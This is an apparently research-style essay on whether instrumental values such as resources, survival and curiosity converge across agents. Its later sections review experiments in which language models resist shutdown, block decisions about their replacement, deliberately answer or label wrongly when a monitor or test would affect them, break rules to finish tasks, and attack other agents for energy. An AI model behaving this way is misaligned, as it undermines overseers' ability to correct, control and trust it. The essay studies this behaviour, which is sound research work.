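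The choice of probability distribution can still introduce human projection. Tarsney compares agents whose utilities are tightly clustered, apart from a few outliers, with agents whose utilities form one high group and one low group. Agents of the first kind mainly want influence over the few extreme outcomes, while those of the second kind want to be sure of getting an outcome in the high group and care much less about which one. A tester should therefore repeat the random draw of utilities with several distributions. If a value passes under only one of them, its success may depend on an undefended assumption about goals.

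### Search for exceptions

Yudkowsky's green button and Gallow's proofs show how to construct exceptions to a proposed universal value, though neither author presented this as a test for projection. Almost every candidate has an exception, so finding one is little evidence that the value is a human projection.

The kind of exception is more informative than the fact that one exists. We learn little about the argument for pressing a button from an agent designed to hate that button. Gallow's example of an agent that wants to deliver milk quickly is more useful because it shows that the usual argument for gathering resources assumes the agent has time to spare.

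A quick version of the test is to reverse the agent's goal. In a form of chess where each player tries to be checkmated, a strong position is still useful, because a player needs one to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate. This suggests that the value of a strong position doesn't come from a wish to win in the ordinary way. But this covers only two agents, and a tester can easily overlook exceptions unlike anyone she knows.

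### Redescribe the outcomes

This test combines Thorstad's Dreamland example with the fact that merging or splitting outcomes changes a count. The tester merges some outcomes that people distinguish, splits some that people treat as one, and repeats the calculation. If the verdict changes, it depended on the original categories, which may have been human ones.

The test can also wrongly flag a value as human projection. For example, adding a complete record of the agent's actions to each outcome can remove a bias towards keeping options open. Failing under one description therefore doesn't refute a value. The tester has to ask whether the agents in question could plausibly care about the differences the new description introduces.

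### Predict what a non-human process will do, then look

The last test checks the tester's own judgment. It draws on Yudkowsky's account of the biologists who expected predators to restrain their breeding. The tester picks a process with a known criterion for success, writes down what she expects it to produce, and compares her prediction with the result, as someone could have done with Wade's beetle experiment. If she keeps predicting what she would like, or what she would find most shocking, she has reason to distrust her intuitions about unfamiliar agents.

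Yudkowsky suggests roughly estimating beforehand how likely a process is to produce a result people like. If a pleasant result takes ten bits of information to specify, a process unrelated to human wishes has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, so a clever argument that it will do so deserves suspicion. The estimate applies only if what people like is unrelated to what helps the process, and the two are often related when it comes to survival.

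Yudkowsky also advises people not to stop at the first argument they like. Some people had argued that a paperclip maximiser would keep humans alive because diverse points of view would help it be creative. He answered that it would look for a better use of the same resources, such as keeping 20 people and randomly altering their brain states.

A successful prediction covers only one process, which may not be an agent. Experiments on language models also need special controls because the models learn from human writing.

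### Resource acquisition under the six tests

Suppose a machine can build one tower. With the materials it has, it can build a small tower in red or blue. If it gathers more materials first, it can build only a large tower, in red, blue, green or white. Resource acquisition passes the test if more than half of agents with random goals would gather first, a threshold chosen in advance.

An unattractive substitute for gathering unclaimed materials is taking them from a neighbour who needs them. If theft is just as likely to succeed and has no other consequences the agent cares about, the calculation is the same, so an argument that supports gathering also supports theft, although "acquiring resources" sounds more respectable.

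In the random draw, each tower has a utility between 0 and 1, and a failed attempt to gather is worth 0. The table compares the earlier figures for independent, uniformly random utilities with new ones for Tarsney's easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents. Indifferent agents choose at random.

| Type of random goal | Share that gathers with no risk of failure | With a 10% risk | With a 25% risk |
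|---|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | 67% | 54% | 37.5% |
| Hard to please: one tower is worth 1, the others 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Easy to please: one tower is worth 0, the others 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A hard-to-please agent whose favourite tower is large gains nothing by starting at once, so it will accept any risk short of certain failure. An easy-to-please agent can always build a small tower that satisfies it, so even a tiny risk will deter it.

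Exceptions are easy to find, and some are ordinary. An agent that wants a tower as soon as possible won't gather resources, nor will one that wants to leave the site alone. But acquiring resources can still be useful when the goal is reversed. An agent that wanted as few towers as possible could use extra equipment to demolish them.

Describing the towers by size and colour weakens the result. With no risk of failure, 67 per cent of agents gather if their utilities for the six towers are unrelated. If only size matters, the share is 50 per cent, so gathering fails the criterion. If utility is the sum of independent random values for size and colour, the share is about 61 per cent. If only colour matters, it is 75 per cent, because gathering makes two more colours available, but any risk of failure pushes it below half.

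In the prediction test, a person who saves money for decades might predict that natural selection will produce animals that gather food throughout their lives. But adult mayflies don't eat. They live for a few days at most, so they have little time to use extra energy.

Resource acquisition is more than a human preference, because it is useful to agents with goals that no person shares. But the claim holds only for agents that have time to use the resources and would gain enough from them to justify the risk, not for all agents. People may overlook these conditions because humans often meet them.

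### The opposite error

A tester who distrusts human-looking values may start rejecting them just because they look human. Researchers who study animal minds have long worried about both wrongly attributing human traits to animals and wrongly denying them. Under Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, they shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. According to Andrews (2020), in *How to Study Animal Minds*, they are also trained not to form relationships with the animals or presume anything about animal consciousness. These rules are all supposed to reduce bias.

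The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that such caution could itself be a bias. In a 1997 article, he coined the word *anthropodenial* for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals" (quoted in A Way with Words' entry on the word). The ethologist Robert Hinde had made a similar complaint in 1982: "Fear of anthropomorphism has caused ethologists to reject many interesting phenomena" (quoted in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, 2024).

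Humans and other apes share ancestors, so when they behave alike, similar mental processes are a reasonable explanation. *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (de Waal, 1999) therefore recommends similarity as the default assumption for humans and their close relatives. An opinion piece in The Scientist, *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, objects that mental continuity is a hypothesis to test, and that de Waal treats it as a fact to illustrate. A researcher can start by assuming similarity and still test it, though the fault would be serious if no evidence could overturn the default.

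Andrews and Huss ask whether it is worse to wrongly attribute a human trait to an animal (anthropomorphism) or to wrongly deny it one, which they call anthropectomy, from the Greek for "human" and "cutting out". Experimenters usually begin with a null hypothesis, which they keep unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. In animal research, this is normally that the animal lacks the human trait. Anthropomorphism is then a Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, and anthropectomy is a Type II error, failing to reject a false one. Psychologists learn that Type I errors are worse, which seems to make anthropomorphism the worse mistake.

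Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, reject this inference. A researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis hasn't claimed that the animal lacks the trait. If she does claim this and the animal has the trait, she has made a false claim, just as she would by wrongly attributing it. Andrews and Huss call this false denial a Type IIA error. Their example is the 2008 claim by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli that the human ability to reinterpret the world symbolically evolved only in our own lineage. Andrews and Huss consider neither kind of false claim worse than the other, calling it "a wash."

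Relabelling the hypotheses doesn't justify favouring one of them. A second entry at A Way with Words quotes Bradshaw and Sapolsky, who in 2006 called anthropodenial the Type I error and anthropomorphism the Type II error. Simplicity doesn't justify favouring one either. Bausman and Halina argue in *Not Null Enough* that the special treatment of a statistical null hypothesis depends on its experimental and mathematical setting, and that researchers can't give a hypothesis the same privilege just because it is simple.

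The same reasoning applies to instrumental values. If an argument for a value rests on projection, the argument fails, but most agents might still pursue the value for some other reason. Claiming that they wouldn't requires a separate argument. De Waal's default doesn't settle whether they would, because agents in general share no ancestor with humans. A presumption of similarity might be reasonable for agents that people have built or trained, but it would have to be based on how people made them.

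*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* explains that some ethologists deliberately project human qualities onto animals to generate hypotheses. But Yudkowsky thinks that a person who lets anthropomorphism suggest an idea has already made most of the mistake, because people tend to look for support for an idea once they have it. The ethologists' method is reasonable when they can then observe the animal. Yudkowsky's warning has more force when the agent is unknown or doesn't exist yet, because observation can't correct a bad hypothesis.

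Even if neither error is worse as a matter of evidence, one may have worse consequences. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That risk is a good reason to take precautions, but the seriousness of the consequences doesn't make power-seeking any more likely.

### Choices that remain with the tester

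An honest tester who applies all six tests still chooses which agents to consider, what situation to put them in and how to describe the outcomes. The machine in the example could build two small towers or four large ones. If those numbers were swapped, the share of random agents that gather would fall from 67 to 33 per cent, even with no risk of failure. None of the tests shows which situation is more typical.

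People with different preferences could design the situations separately, or someone could design them without knowing which value they would test. This would make it harder to favour a particular value, but the designers might all share the same human assumptions.

Thorstad argues that the case for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about how agents work, what they can learn and how people train them. Researchers can look for evidence about those assumptions when they study a particular kind of agent, but for agents in general they can only vary the assumptions and report which ones change the answer.

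## Are creativity, curiosity and cooperation useful to most agents?

People admire creativity, curiosity and cooperation, so an argument that every agent needs them deserves extra scrutiny. "Creativity", which Roko listed as a universal instrumental value, also needs a definition, because the word has at least three common meanings:

- **Searching for new means:** looking for better ways to reach a goal.
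- **Gathering information:** exploring in order to learn something that could affect a decision. "Curiosity" often means this too.
- **Valuing novelty for its own sake:** wanting new ideas or experiences whether or not they serve another goal.

Searching for means and gathering information can be instrumental values, but valuing novelty for its own sake is a final goal. So even if a paperclip maximiser would look for better machinery, it wouldn't necessarily care about originality or art.

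### Searching for new means

Suppose an agent thinks of plans one at a time. Each plan is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the agent can always go back to its best plan so far. If that plan is worth *x*, one more idea will improve on it by an average of

(1 − *x*)²/2.

The agent should keep searching while the expected gain from another idea is worth more than the time and effort it takes. If each idea takes time and effort worth 0.02, the agent should stop once it has a plan worth at least 0.8, which takes five ideas on average. If each takes 0.005, it should keep searching until it has a plan worth at least 0.9, which takes ten on average. If each takes more than 0.5, an agent that already has a plan should stop at once, even if the plan is worthless.

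Most agents that can think with few resources and haven't yet found a very good plan have a reason to search for new ways to reach their goals. But this is much narrower than the creativity people admire. If copying a rival's plan takes less effort than inventing one, an agent has reason to copy it. The same argument supports inventing new kinds of fraud, if fraud would serve the agent's goal.

### Good's theorem

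The case for gathering information rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all given similar arguments earlier.

Good compares an agent that chooses now with one that first sees the result of a free observation. He proves that the agent can't lower its expected utility by looking first:

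Σ P(e) × max EU(A given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(A given e).

The sums are over the possible results *e*, and "max" means the value for the best available act A. The agent can choose a different act for each result on the left side, but has to choose one act for all of them on the right. As in Tarsney's argument about information, an agent that looks first can still ignore what it sees, so it never does worse on average. It does better on average unless one act is best for every result.

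Neth illustrates this in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. Betting now has an expected value of −$0.50, so it is better not to bet. But one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and the other has the same chance if it is sunny. After hearing an accurate weather forecast, the bettor can back the likelier horse, with an expected value of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25. The bettor could still lose that bet, but Good claims only that they can't expect to be worse off for hearing the forecast.

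This result is stronger than any proved for resources or survival, because it does not assume that goals are drawn at random. The inequality holds for every utility function that assigns values to the outcomes of acts but not to knowledge itself.

### When free information does harm

The theorem assumes that the observation changes only the agent's beliefs. The online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off choosing without it. One could reply that the information isn't free, since it destroys something the reader values. The theorem then still holds, but nobody can tell whether information is free without knowing something about the agent's goals.

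In another of the essay's examples, an agent must choose a black or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box contains $1. If not, the white box contains $2. The other box is always empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, it would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. But once it has looked, it will conclude that the predictor expected it to look and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by its original estimate. An agent that judges acts by what they cause should therefore not look, even though looking takes no effort.

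Other agents can have the same effect without special powers of prediction. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* presents a game by Martin Osborne in which neither player knows which of two equally likely situations they are in. Without this knowledge, the second player chooses a safe option, the first player responds generously, and each gets 2. If the second player learns the situation, she will be tempted by a different option that gives the first player nothing unless he protects himself. He knows this and protects himself, so she gets at most 1.5. She would do better to turn the information down, as long as he knew that she had.

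Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will draw the right conclusions. Neth argues that even a perfectly rational agent shouldn't be certain of this, since an injury or a psychological quirk could interfere. In the horse race, suppose the bettor might read the forecast backwards and back the wrong horse, which has an expected value of −$1.25. If the chance of this is *r*, hearing the forecast is worth

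(1 − *r*) × $0.25 − *r* × $1.25 = $0.25 − $1.50*r*.

This is negative if *r* is above one in six, so the bettor should then refuse to listen.

The theorem also requires beliefs to be precise probabilities. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany won the next football World Cup, but wouldn't sell such a ticket for less than 90, so no single probability describes his belief. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result doesn't extend to agents like this under the plausible decision theories for them.

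These exceptions matter most for agents that deal with others or doubt their own reasoning. When an expected-utility maximiser is alone and its environment doesn't react to what it knows, it has few reasons to refuse information that takes no time or resources to gather, though most information takes some.

### Two levers

Suppose a machine can pull either of two levers, each of which sometimes delivers one unit of whatever the machine wants. The left lever delivers a unit with a known probability of 0.6. The right lever's probability is unknown and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The machine can pull the left lever every time, or try the right one once and then commit to whichever looks better.

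A first pull of the right lever pays half the time. If it does, the machine's estimate of that lever rises to 2/3, so it stays with the right lever. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the machine goes back to the left lever. With *N* pulls in all, the expected total is

1/2 + (*N* − 1) × (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.6) = 0.5 + 0.633 × (*N* − 1),

compared with 0.6*N* for never trying the right lever. The difference is exactly (*N* − 4)/30, so the trial is worthwhile only if the machine has more than four pulls.

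| Total pulls | Never try the right lever | Try it once, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

Trying the right lever loses an average of 0.1 units on the first pull and gains 1/30 of a unit on each later one. If the machine could watch somebody else try that lever, it would lose nothing and Good's theorem would apply, so the information would be worth having even with one pull left.

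The exact threshold depends on the machine's strategy. A machine that could still abandon the right lever after later poor results would average 2.43 units from four pulls, so the trial is already worthwhile for it at four. With three pulls, it should still stay with the left lever.

Curiosity also depends on how much the machine already knows. Suppose it started with the same ignorance but has since seen the right lever pay 50 times in 100 pulls. Its estimate is 0.5, and another success would raise this only to about 0.505, so one more try couldn't change its choice, no matter how many pulls remained.

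These figures are the same whether the levers deliver paperclips or digits of pi. Curiosity of this kind is therefore useful to agents with very different goals, but only while they have something relevant to learn and enough time to use it. A machine that pulled the right-hand lever out of curiosity on its last turn would get 0.5 units on average instead of 0.6.

### Curiosity as a built-in reward

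People and animals often explore with no particular use in mind. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and children start exploring soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful. If this tendency evolved, a taste for novelty might itself be useful.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this idea with simulated agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They kept an agent's rewards separate from its "fitness", a score for how much it ate. They ran the same learning program with thousands of different reward functions in many environments, and looked for the reward function that produced the highest average fitness.

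In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put food and water in different corners of a grid. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that did better than the best function rewarding only eating also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be moderate, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

In another experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more rewarding than leaving it shut. Agents with this reward function kept opening the empty boxes, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

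Singh, Lewis and colleagues found the largest effect in a later experiment, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird couldn't see it without going there. It planned as if what it could currently observe was all it needed to know, so it didn't keep track of which corridors it had just checked.

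| What the bird was rewarded for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only worms usually got stuck, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. The best reward function gave much more weight to doing something different than to eating.

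This seems to support the view that even a love of novelty for its own sake is useful, though it was useful by the researchers' measure of success, and only because of the bird's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The novelty reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, and a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead did just as well without it. It helped most in between, where it sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

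When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, they also tested a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and used this in its planning. It ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird with the novelty reward. So the novelty reward was a fairly good substitute for memory, though not as good as memory itself.

The researchers also decided which rewards were possible. In the worm experiments, the search could only adjust the balance between eating and novelty, so it couldn't have discovered a preference for anything else. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that a limited learner may serve its purpose better if a designer, or natural selection, gives it final goals that differ from that purpose. They aren't evidence that an agent with unknown goals would value novelty. Agents may have less need for a taste for novelty as they get better at planning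 and remembering, although any agent will have some limits in a complicated enough world.

### Cooperation or elimination

Cooperation is proposed as a universal means because agents with different goals can often get more by trading and dividing up work than by acting separately. The commenter Marcello objected to Roko's list by raising the opposite candidate, destroying all rival agents. Each strategy would give an agent more of what it wants in some circumstances, so we need to compare them under the same conditions.

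Suppose two machines share a site. If they trade, each gets 6 units of resources a month. If one attacks the other, it spends the first month fighting and gets nothing. If the attack succeeds, the other machine is destroyed and the attacker gets 10 units a month from then on. If it fails, the attacker is destroyed. Over *N* months, trade is worth 6*N*, while an attack that succeeds with probability *q* is worth 10*q*(*N* − 1). The table gives the chance of success above which attacking is better, and includes a version in which the fighting permanently ruins a fifth of the site.

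| Months at the site | Fighting does no lasting damage | Fighting ruins a fifth of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | Never better |
| 12 | 65% | 82% |
| 120 | 61% | 76% |

Whether a machine should trade or attack depends mostly on relative strength. Machines of equal strength, each with an even chance of winning, should trade in every case, but a machine that is almost certain to win should attack in most of them. Even certain victory would be worse than trade if fighting ruined half the site, leaving the winner only 5 a month, or if the other machine had skills that the winner couldn't replace.

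The prospect of future trade deters an agent from cheating its partner, but not from eliminating it. Suppose a machine can cheat its partner to get 10 units this month, after which the partner refuses to trade and the cheat gets only 4 a month by working alone. If the site might close at the end of any month, honesty is better when the chance of its staying open for another month is above two thirds. But a longer future makes eliminating the partner more attractive, as the table shows, because the winner has longer to benefit from sole control.

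Distrust also makes conflict more attractive. If the machine thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its partner will destroy it at the outset unless it attacks first, a year of attempted trade is worth only 0.8 × 72 = 57.6. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 52 per cent, instead of 65. Each machine might attack to avoid being attacked first, even if both would have preferred to trade.

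Agents can sometimes reduce distrust by making themselves easier to check or giving the other side some protection. Wheeler describes the economist George Akerlof's example of used-car dealers, who know which of their cars are bad. Customers who can't tell which ones are bad may refuse to buy, which hurts honest dealers too. Dealers overcame this distrust by certifying their cars and offering warranties. An agent that needs partners could have similar reasons to reveal information about itself, although an agent strong enough to do without them might not.

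The comparison also depends on what the agents want. The table assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. A machine that needs only 6 units a month gains nothing from sole control, so it has no reason to attack a partner it trusts, however weak. Another machine might care directly about its partner's fate and prefer to keep it alive or destroy it, regardless of the effect on resources.

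## Do AI systems seek survival and resources for their own reasons, or copy people?

Language models are the most capable agents that researchers can test for convergent instrumental values, but they are first trained to predict human writing. That writing includes survival stories, fiction about machines that resist shutdown, and papers predicting that AI systems will do so. If a model then resists shutdown, it may have reasoned that it can't finish its task once it is off, or it may just be continuing a story like those in its training text.

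Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several processes that could produce the same behaviour: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, a trained habit such as finishing the task, and pursuing a genuine goal. An agent with a goal might want survival as a means or for its own sake, which makes five explanations with different predictions:

- **Imitation:** resistance should be more common when the situation resembles a human struggle for life or a film about a rogue machine. It should also depend on how the training text portrays machines.
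- **An ambiguous instruction:** resistance should disappear once somebody makes clear that the order to stop takes priority.
- **A trained habit:** resistance should appear whenever a task is unfinished, even if finishing it no longer serves any purpose.
- **Means-end reasoning:** resistance should depend on whether staying on would help the agent reach its goal. An agent with an equally good replacement would have no reason to resist.
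- **Survival as a final goal:** resistance should continue after the task is finished.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a model may have learned to plan by imitating people who plan.

### Agents that learned nothing from people

Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for memory or processing time. They aren't trained on human writing, so they can't be imitating it. Suppose two kinds start in equal numbers and copy themselves at the same rate, but accidents delete 10 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second in each round. After 20 rounds, the first kind outnumbers the second by more than ten to one.

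Selection has favoured survival here, but no program has chosen it, and none needs to represent its own future. Selection can also work against survival. If survivors of the fragile kind left 30 per cent more copies in each round than survivors of the sturdy kind, the fragile kind would outnumber the sturdy one by about 18 to one after 20 rounds. The spread of durable programs is therefore not evidence that agents with goals would choose to survive.

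Human interests can still enter such simulations through the programmers. In Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, agents competed for resources by following simple rules. The agents had no human text to imitate, but Epstein and Axtell wrote the rules they followed.

A reinforcement learner is closer to the agents in the arguments for convergence. It tries actions and gradually repeats those that lead to more reward. Suppose a machine can run for ten steps and gets one unit of reward for each step it works, but will be shut down after the fourth. If it uses the first step to prevent the shutdown, it gets no reward for that step but 9 units in total instead of 4. It will therefore learn by trial and error to prevent the shutdown, even without any training on text about death.

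The machine may have learned only a habit. Suppose the rules change so that work after the fourth step earns nothing. Preventing the shutdown now leads to 3 units instead of 4. A machine that plans and knows about the change will immediately stop preventing the shutdown. A machine that only repeats what earned rewards before will keep preventing it until it learns from experience that this earns less. Similarly, simulated agents in the earlier experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto did better with rewards that discouraged thirst, without having to understand why water was useful.

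These cases establish that self-preserving behaviour doesn't require human writing. They don't establish why a language model shows it.

### Experiments on current language models

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person asked an agent with software tools to make a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. The study counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the needed outcome never happened. The self-preservation rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

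This broad definition covers agents that protest and then comply, and agents that hand the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed it back in 43 per cent of its cases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that doing so can be reasonable. The overall rate is therefore less informative than the changes between versions of the same scenario.

In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers changed one feature at a time. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, it blocked the needed outcome in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24 per cent. Episodes in which the agent explained itself by citing its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of the total, while those in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, the cases that mentioned the task roughly halved and those about the agent's fate did not change.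 Self-preservation in these models therefore seems to have at least two sources.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would bear the cost of a decision:

| What the agent was asked to do | Rate in the first version | Rate in the comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples for training a deception detector | 21% when the detector would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee |
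| Take a knowledge test | 24% when a high score would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Make a cost cut | 51% when it would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% when only the agent's memory was at stake | 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes |

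The rates for the first two tasks are the share of episodes in which the agent deliberately gave wrong labels or answers. A habit of finishing tasks doesn't explain these differences, because the task was the same in both versions. But a model playing a character with something to lose might behave the same way as one that reasons about its own future. In the other two comparisons, agents resisted at least as often when something other than themselves was at stake, so the label "self-preservation" may be misleading.

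Resources may matter more to these agents than survival. The agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69 per cent of episodes, the highest rate among nine types of decision, while resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle. This fits the argument that resources help with almost any task, but some types had few scenarios, so the ranking is uncertain.

### When a shortcut is useful

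In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied usefulness and framing separately. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions was against the rules. Some shortcuts involved acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, and others were ordinary rule-breaking. Each job had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 trials. The models took the shortcut in 86 trials (5.1 per cent).

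| Change to the situation | Change in the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| The shortcut is permitted | +6.2 |
| The rule against the shortcut is vague | +4.8 |
| The job is described as critical | 0.0 |
| A threat to the agent's existence is added to the critical job | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the job | −7.6 |

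The last row is the best evidence here for means-end reasoning. Models used a permitted shortcut in about 8 per cent of trials when it helped with the task, and in about 0.5 per cent when it didn't. If they had been imitating stories about machines trying to survive, the threat to their existence should have made more difference than it did.

The experiment doesn't rule out a trained habit of finishing the job, since a model with that habit would also have little reason to take a shortcut that didn't help. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed by reading the records, the model had tried the official procedure first. This suggests persistence with a task more than a plan to gain power. The behaviour also wasn't universal. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

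A threat to the agent made little difference in this experiment, but a milder consequence halved the rate of blocked outcomes in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. Both findings may be correct, because this experiment measured rule-breaking to finish a job, while Zhang and colleagues measured responses to a decision about the agent itself. A model's behavior can change when it is asked to delete itself but not when it is threatened with deletion while working on something else.

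### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

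At first, the researchers told these models to finish the problems but did not tell them to allow the shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers also told the models that this instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports similar experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, with 1,000 trials of each version. The researchers counted a response as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and so accepted shutdown. They therefore counted harmless responses, such as trying to submit answers early, as non-compliance.

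| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may happen, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The o3 and o4-mini models also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 trials each. If a model complies in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of resistance in that situation is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

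These results are strong evidence against a robust final goal of survival in these models. A model with such a goal should have resisted at least somewhat when the alternative was being wiped, or when its task was already complete. The results are still consistent with means-end reasoning. An agent that wants only to finish its problems has a reason to avoid shutdown before it finishes and none afterwards, which matches the observed behavior.

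Commenters on the article disagreed about this point. One thought that the models had recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goal, but that explicit instructions outweighed this reasoning. Another distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because of its current task, from a "general" tendency that training produces across all tasks, and thought the experiment gave no evidence of the general kind. The first commenter replied that the theory of convergence predicts exactly the narrow kind, in which a model avoids shutdown for the sake of whatever task it has.

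The first commenter is right that the theory doesn't require a separate drive. But these models all had the same goal, so the experiment supports at most one instance of the pattern.

More recent models also mention their tasks when they don't stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) found three recurring explanations: the request might not be authorised, the task came first, or the work was nearly done. Models mostly questioned whether a request was genuine if it mentioned an emergency, and mostly put the task first if it mentioned a scheduled shutdown. These explanations fit both a habit and a plan, and they may not be the real causes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents' statements matched their actions in only 43 per cent of self-preservation cases.

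### A simulated struggle for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, where agents use up energy as they move or wait, and die when they run out. The instructions listed the available actions, including sharing energy, reproducing and attacking other agents, but gave no goal.

In one test, two agents with little energy stood next to each other, with no more energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling each model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 0, while Gemini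 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50.

All of these rates are multiples of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one when its rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. That change is large, but six trials would be too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest the fall may mean that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But it could equally mean that the model was continuing different kinds of story. The instructions used words such as "die" and "kill", listed each agent's parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". These cues could have led the model to imitate how people write about starvation. Masumori and Ikegami also offer a similar explanation, saying that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models learn these patterns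 from it.

In another test, they told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps. Nearly all the models headed for it when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for four of the eight models. An agent that cared only about treasure would also have no reason to enter the poison if it expected to die before reaching the treasure, so the drop may not show that the models chose survival over the task. Three models complied every time, and on average they got only about half as far as on the safe path.

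### Answers on paper

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, tests models with 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another model then judges whether each response contains instrumentally convergent behaviour. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it measures only models' written responses, not their actions.

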